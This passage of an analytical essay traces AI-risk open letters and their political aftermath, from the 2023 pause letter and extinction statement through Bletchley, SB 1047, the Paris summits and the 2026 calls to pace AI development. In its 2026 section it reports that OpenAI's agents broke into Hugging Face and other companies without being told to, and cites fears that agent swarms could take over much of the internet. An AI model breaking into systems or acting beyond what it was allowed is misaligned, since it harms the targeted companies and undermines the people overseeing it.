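Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 people: the first 100 signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer from MIT. Of these, 37 contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. The early signers were especially important because their names gave the letter its authority. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

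Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, though a few did. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Vardi signed anyway and valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to influence the public.

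Many signatories were more worried about existing problems, such as propaganda, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training machines by reward, complained that AI companies were testing new designs on the public, which no civil engineer would do with a bridge. Others wanted to reach regulators or give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

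So people signed an expensive request without holding the beliefs that would justify it. One explanation is that it wasn't expensive for them. Suppose that a signer values the publicity at a units, thinks the letter has a probability π of causing a pause, and expects a pause to have a net value of v. Signing makes sense when

a + π × v > 0.

In the earlier example, someone who puts the risk at 1% expects a pause to gain 1,000 units and lose 5,000, so v is −4,000. If this person thinks the letter has a 1% chance of success, the expected loss from signing is 40 units, and a modest liking for the publicity outweighs it. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 2,000 units. Signing a demand that nobody expects to succeed therefore carries little more expected loss than signing a request for research.

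Signing would have put more pressure on the heads of the AI companies than on professors, who could sign and carry on as before. Altman, for example, could have stopped OpenAI's next training run himself, and it would have been embarrassing to sign and then not do so. That may be one reason few people at the leading laboratories signed.

The study is too small to show what share of all signers feared extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those with graver fears may have been more or less willing than others to answer a student's email. But the study does disprove the assumption that everyone who signed the letter endorsed its reasons. Struckman and Kupiec also let the respondents approve how the paper represented them, so the quotations are unlikely to misstate their views.

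### The extinction statement

CAIS released its statement on 30 May 2023. The signers said in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities. They mentioned no probability, date, law or pause.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short because a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, he also feared that "people might object to small details" in a longer text. The pause letter had contained many details that critics could object to.

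Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said that even AI researchers wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers". This is the theory of pluralistic ignorance again, and CAIS gathered signatures in an order that suited it. It first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. The statement then reached the big laboratories, where employees could see who had already signed.

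More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the center verified signatures by email or personal contact, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The list on the center's site includes Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author.

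Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the mild 2015 letter. Hinton and Bengio also signed the blunter extinction statement, but LeCun did not. A signature on the statement is therefore much better evidence of what the signer believes than a signature on the earlier letter.

The statement is still compatible with a very wide range of risk estimates. About eight billion people were alive in 2023, so a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, somewhat more than the official worldwide count for COVID-19. Someone with that estimate could sincerely call the risk a global priority, as could someone who put it at 50%. "Alongside" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal in importance or merely on the same list. CAIS chose the stronger reading in the headline of its press release, where it described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

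Because the 22-word statement requested no action, it attracted company leaders who had the power to act. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the call for a pause. He thought it appealed to company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

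He was right about the second part. The statement would be an odd choice as advertising, though, because a company that admits its product might contribute to human extinction gives an argument to anyone who wants to regulate it. The statement didn't commit Altman to supporting regulation, but he was already calling for it in public. Earlier that month he had told senators that advanced AI warranted government intervention, and Roose noted that Altman supported licences for the makers of the largest models.

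### From the letters to Bletchley Park

Britain is the clearest example of how the warnings reached a government. On 29 March 2023, the day newspapers reported the pause letter, ministers published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In April they promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement appeared six days later. On a visit to Washington in early June, Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety.

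The order of events suggests that the letters weren't the only influence, and perhaps not the main one. The company chiefs and Sunak had discussed the subject before any of the chiefs signed the statement. But politicians did use its single sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, then said that this was not something to lose sleep over and that Britain would not rush to regulate. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, remarks on the "surprising tables" the question had reached, including in the White House.

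The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on breaking German codes. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named problems of control as one possible source. They also listed bias, privacy and disinformation, but did not mention extinction. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again.

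FLI's Asilomar principles had needed the support of 90% of the attendees, but the Bletchley Declaration needed the agreement of every government that was going to sign it, which gave the most reluctant one even more control over the wording. In some ways the declaration resembled the 2015 open letter, since it put near-term and distant dangers side by side and promised research. Its one large advance was that governments accepted in writing that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

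The practical results went a little further. Sunak turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute (since renamed), which gave the government its own staff to test advanced models. Several governments, not including China, reached a voluntary agreement with leading companies on testing new models before release. The summit also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio. The pause that the open letter had called for eight months earlier had not happened.

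On the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had helped to build the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, praised the campaigners' work but warned that such rapid success could provoke a backlash. If AI capable of causing extinction was still a decade away, the public would have ten years to decide that the warnings had been a false alarm.

This was awkward for people who thought early preparation was essential, because a warning early enough to be useful will look wrong for a while, especially if it is loud. Later warnings would have avoided some of the embarrassment but left less time to build an institute or negotiate with China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern applied less to the mild letter of 2015, whose signers had made no predictions that could prove wrong.

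### The charge of distraction

Some critics thought the warnings were already doing harm. The first source FLI cited in the pause letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, publicly rejected the letter within days.

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying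 automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Axbom (2023) quotes another passage, in which they said they were not surprised that a "longtermist organization" would write such a letter, but were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed it.

The critics made two separate objections. One was that attention is limited, so a minister or journalist who worries about extinction has less time for biased software. The other was that people who talk about machines escaping control may forget to blame the company that chose to build and sell them.

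Others also objected that such warnings drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained to Sunak that the event focused on remote risks and left out the people AI was already affecting. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it wasn't existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

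The mainstream framing listed near and distant problems together, which works only if people think attention to one helps the other. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers thought the two competed for attention, so a letter that listed both looked to them like an attempt to use their research for somebody else's cause.

Some signers disagreed. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, although he had more reason than most to fear that AI would draw attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he still hoped it "might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". FLI could also answer that many of the measures on its list, such as liability for harm and independent audits, would help people whom AI was already hurting.

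### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing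 various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis, however, is about ratings of immediate harms, and these changed as follows among people who had read the existential headlines:

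| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

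A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The p-values here are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a study with many tests will produce some striking results by chance.

Six of the seven changes were contrary to the distraction hypothesis. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third, larger experiment. A rough calculation from that experiment's unadjusted p-value gives a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, compared with existential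 harms.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to present harms. Hoes said only, in a notice from the University of Zurich, that people can talk about distant dangers without automatically losing sight of current ones. But participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from years of news coverage.

Participants could also give every harm the highest rating. A minister with one bill to draft, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between harms, and Myers West was worried about those choices. Participants in some of the experiments did rank the risks against one another, which is closer to making such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the separate ratings.

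*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, interprets the result similarly. It finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require comparing what regulators and funders worked on before and after the spring of 2023, and separating the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT. Testing the complaint about blame would require a different experiment, in which people read about a machine escaping control and then say how responsible they hold the company that built it.

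## Requests and opposition in the political disputes of 2024 to 2026

The Bletchley summit ended with promises of research and voluntary testing. Campaigners then asked for laws, and a law has to specify which companies have duties and who can punish them. People who could ignore a mild open letter now had a reason to organise against the proposed laws.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. If a developer broke these rules and its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, California's attorney general could sue. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm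 of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

The bill would have directly imposed costs on perhaps half a dozen companies, and most of them objected. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its models, feared being held liable for what others did with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill, although few start-ups would ever spend $100 million on training one model. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill.

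The bill also divided scientists. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. People on both sides had signed the 2015 letter.

Both chambers approved the final version by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had set the $100 million threshold to spare start-ups, but it became the official reason for rejecting the bill. This objection is unlikely to have motivated the companies lobbying for a veto, since none of them was asking for a broader law.

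A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls it the first major American AI safety bill to pass.

### The Paris summit and the renamed institutes

France hosted the next big summit in the Bletchley series in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in its commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations used nearby hotels to present their work on security threats, and the scientific report commissioned by the Bletchley summit was presented in a back room. A speaker in the opening address told delegates they could dismiss existential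 risk as science fiction.

The Paris summit's closing declaration contained almost no demands. In it, fifty-eight countries, including China and India, called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, pointed out that the declaration included nothing concrete about risks and did not mention the scientific report. Tegmark complained that it ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

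Even so, the United States and Britain refused to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government found the text too vague about global governance and objected that it did not address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned delegates that excessive regulation could hold the industry back. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

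The drafters of the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration removed nearly all discussion of AI risk to win over reluctant signers. The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which started the summits, still did not sign.

Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security.

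Both institutes kept testing advanced models after "safety" was removed from their names, and the British one launched its alignment fund that July. In Britain, the change mainly affected the half of the coalition concerned with bias. For ten years the framing had listed biased software alongside machines beyond human control, but when the government had to narrow the list, it kept catastrophic risks and removed bias.

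### A proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI made its most demanding request yet. The 30-word Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would immediately hurt a few companies that had made superintelligence their goal, and their investors. It would also delay any medicines that superintelligence might discover.

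Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as they had with earlier statements. More surprisingly, politicians and broadcasters also signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, the conservative radio host Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. No chief executive of a leading AI company signed, though several had signed the extinction statement.

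As with the pause letter, most signers had little to lose, so readers can't tell from their signatures how large they thought the risk was. The signatures are still some evidence about the politics of the issue, because Bannon evidently didn't expect his audience to punish him for supporting a ban on the industry's main goal.

In the statement, FLI did not define superintelligence precisely enough for a regulator to recognise an attempt to build it. It also did not specify how large a majority of scientists would make a consensus or how to enforce the ban in other countries. A longer text could have answered some of these questions, but Bannon and Rice might have disagreed about the answers.

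### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's current and former chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever.

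The signers were still asking for little. The government would have to pay for research and diplomacy, and no company would have to slow down. But the tools' only use is to slow AI down, so the signers had publicly conceded that a slowdown might be necessary. OpenAI itself endorsed the effort, writing that "at some point in the future" the world would need to pace AI's advance. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for starting early because, without groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

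Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much as bank supervisors sit inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
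3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing pace. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He said he had thought a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or to act alone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but it doesn't address the other uses FLI had proposed for a pause, such as writing shared safety protocols and setting up regulators, which would not have needed a stronger model.

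Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the direction within a day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds in nine hours. President Trump, however, dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), while Democrats pressed for action. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, noted that members of Congress had already drafted the antitrust exemption the laboratories wanted, but the bill getting a vote that week was about who pays for data centres' electricity.

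On 29 September the White House offered a less demanding alternative, a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

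At the end of November, Amodei asked for a law. The principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested the government be able to block training or release. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", which was accurate for Republicans in Washington but not for Anthropic's competitors.

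Other people worried about AI risk thought Amodei, who still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", was asking for far too little. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the danger very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wanted to pause AI research at once and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

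*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) focused on what Anthropic would do without a law. The company promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He assumed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would then add 84 days under Anthropic's promise and between 360 and 540 days under the proposed law, which is more useful but still well short of what Lifland wanted.

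### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, between Amodei's two essays, a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call returned to the approach of FLI's 2015 letter, listing the economic, scientific and social benefits of AI before any danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the first signers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the full text, names nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

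Heads of government signed a text about "model misalignment, including loss of control", terms that FLI had confined to an attachment in 2015. The developers also promised to build ways of shutting down models they control, even during training.

The signers promised very little on outside testing, though. They will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no evaluators today could cite its existing practice. The signers also committed to comply strictly with safety standards set by national authorities, which has no effect in a country that has set none. The document contains no deadline and no level of risk at which a company must stop. The French safety group CeSIA criticized the document as weak.

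Macron could probably have had a stricter text with fewer signatories. The companies that signed were already telling governments they wanted binding rules, so it is odd that nobody asked them for more. One explanation is that a company can sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still avoid a promise that binds only those who make it.

### The charge of alarmism

One of the two main charges made by opponents of these requests was that the danger was a fantasy of "doomers", and that acting on it would deprive Americans of growth, jobs and their lead over China. When Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, launched in August 2025, its leaders described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and build a patchwork of state regulation.

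That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI (AI that can do whatever people can) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". They had a point about some of the forecasts. Most of the AI safety advocates Obsolete interviewed had pushed back their own AGI dates slightly over the previous year.

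Russell answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away. She added that forecasts across the field had shortened from many decades to between a few years and 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had led the "AI 2027" forecast, called the two officials' remarks "deranged and/or dishonest".

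One disappointing product was not good evidence about where AI was heading, and the claim was out of date within a year. By the summer of 2026, advances had sped up and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies without being told to. The episode also bears out Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning of a backlash, which came after about two years.

Some people also still suspected that companies use such warnings as advertising. Basu reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for or against that suspicion, because lawyers try to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect the company.

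### The charge of regulatory capture

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still distrust companies that ask for rules. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm later helped fund Leading the Future, explained this suspicion by analogy with the prohibition of alcohol. Baptists campaigned for prohibition because they thought drinking was wicked, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared safety advocates to the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies who wanted protection from start-ups to the bootleggers.

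Sincerity is a poor defence because, as in the story, a sincere Baptist can still help a bootlegger. Answering the charge requires showing who would gain from a particular rule.

Sacks has pressed the charge of regulatory capture most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei published his proposals in November 2026, Sacks objected that they impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

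Fixed costs favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. A law can exempt the start-up, however. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $10 million would be less than 2%. The charge is therefore much stronger against a law without a threshold. The problem with thresholds, as Newsom argued, is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule that covered those models would bear out Sacks's complaint.

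The proposed speed limit could weaken or protect the leading companies' position, depending on which developers it covers. Anthropic's voluntary version covers only models that advance the frontier, so it slows whoever is ahead and lets others catch up. It would be strange for a leading company to seek this if it wanted to keep competitors down. A limit on every large developer would do more to keep the current leaders ahead.

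Sacks made another argument in September, when he told Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, argued that this exposed the companies, since nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down. The challenge was a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic later partly met it by delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The request for a law still stands, because the obstacles that Alexander and Benton had described, rivals who carry on and antitrust law, would remain. Amodei replied, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

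Critics on the left made the same charge but drew the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for thinking no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself.

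The movement's long friendship with AI companies may have made the charge that it served their interests more believable, but that friendship can't have been the only cause of the opposition. The think tank that called FLI's organisers Luddites in 2015 did so before Anthropic existed, and officials who dislike regulation would have found some objection to it anyway. The record also contradicts the simplest form of the charge, since most of the big companies fought SB 1047 and a ban on superintelligence would have hurt the industry leaders most.

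But the friendship gave critics true facts to cite, such as the effective altruists' early investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board. The association also hurt advocates who had kept their distance. The most avoidable loss of support was probably among people like Karpf and Noah, who already favoured strict rules and did not object to slowing the companies down, but encountered the idea as a proposal from a company's chief executive.

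### Leicht on first impressions and neutral experts

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in an essay after the 2025 Paris summit that the methods safety advocates had used successfully in 2023 could not work again. His main example of their success was Rishi Sunak. Politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Safety advocates did so, and included their warnings in the explanation. Leicht thought this success had depended on two conditions.

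The strategy required advocates to reach politicians who had not yet formed opinions about AI. By 2025 most politicians had opinions, and some overestimated their knowledge. They no longer wanted a briefing, so advocates had to argue for a policy against other lobbyists, which takes allies and political favours.

The experts also had to look neutral. Leicht observed that after SB 1047, one search could show which side an expert had taken. A Republican who heard a good national security argument for AI safety would still ask whether the other party had wanted the same thing the year before. A reader of the essay compared this with the 1950s debate over a nuclear test ban, when scientists campaigned on their expertise until equally qualified scientists, including Edward Teller, spoke up against them. Pioneers of machine learning likewise took both sides in the California dispute.

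Leicht then looked for another source of influence and found little. People tell pollsters that they support AI safety rules, but they don't choose candidates on that basis. No party had adopted the cause. Democrats had supported it enough to make Republicans hostile, but not enough that they would pass safety rules when they returned to power. He also considered what Americans call Secret Congress, the bipartisan legislation that passes because it attracts little attention. This works only for measures that impose small burdens, since larger ones give somebody a reason to start a partisan fight.

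That last point is a political version of the case for requests that are easy to grant, and it also shows their limit. If only such requests can pass unnoticed, a movement that needs something hard to grant will eventually have to fight for it publicly.

Leicht warned against changing the label without changing the policy. In his example, Saulus, the former head of AI safety, visits Congress as Paulus, head of AI security, and everyone recognises him. Leicht also advised against supporting state bills, because opponents would blame the movement for every failure in them.

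Leicht's account of 2023 is convincing, and the Paris summit fits it well. Some of his predictions have held up less well. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but by September Senator Jon Ossoff was campaigning on it in Georgia and Obama was urging presidential hopefuls to develop a "very clear plan". Leicht had allowed that an accident might change the politics, and the one involving OpenAI's runaway agents seems to have done so. His advice about the states also looks too cautious, since SB 53 became law and Amodei treated it as a basis for federal law.

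The messengers also changed, and those who got attention in 2026 were employees and executives of AI companies, who are far from neutral. Their warnings carried weight because they seemed to run against the speakers' own interests. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture challenged that impression, and may explain why a company's plea for regulation persuaded so few Republicans.

### Parties, voters and industry

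Politicians had begun to divide by party over AI regulation, which commentators often call "polarised". In September 2026 Trump, Vance and Johnson resisted new rules, while leading Democrats asked for them. There were exceptions. Bannon was due to speak at the same conference as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

Voters were much closer together, at least in the polls of 2025:

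| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 50% |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 36% | 54% |

The Pew figures include people who lean towards each party. The 18-point gap on trust is large, but a Republican president was in office, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. Large majorities in both parties wanted some rules. A poll FLI commissioned for its superintelligence statement found that 64% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or none ever, and that only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. FLI had an interest in that result, but the result agrees with Gallup's.

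Fear of extinction was less widespread, with 43% of Americans telling YouGov in mid-2025 that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. A politician could therefore find far more support for safety rules than for the belief that had led campaigners to propose them. All these polls predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026. None measures how much people care about AI compared with prices or immigration, which was Leicht's objection.

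Legislators crossed party lines more often than the speeches suggest. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The bill passed by a single vote, without any Democratic support. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators agreed less than that vote implies, because a compromise had just collapsed and some who had favoured the ban joined the winning side. The state laws also dealt with matters such as child safety and faked videos, which have little to do with catastrophe. The New York Senate's vote on the RAISE Act that June is better evidence, since the bill was about severe harm from the most advanced models. It passed by 58 to 1, so most of the chamber's Republicans must have supported it. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, which a Democrat had introduced and a Democratic legislature had passed.

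Donors on both sides of the dispute over AI rules have looked for allies in both parties. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025 and was ready to spend it on candidates of either party who opposed state AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one set up Public First to support candidates who favoured safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. These are early sums, not totals for the election.

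Before 2026, the sharpest split was between a public that wanted rules and companies that mostly didn't. By late 2026 the industry was also divided. Brockman, who called for shared limits on superintelligence in November, had been one of the founding backers of Leading the Future. The two positions can be reconciled, because the fund says it wants one national law instead of fifty state laws, but until then it had spent mainly on trying to stop state regulation.

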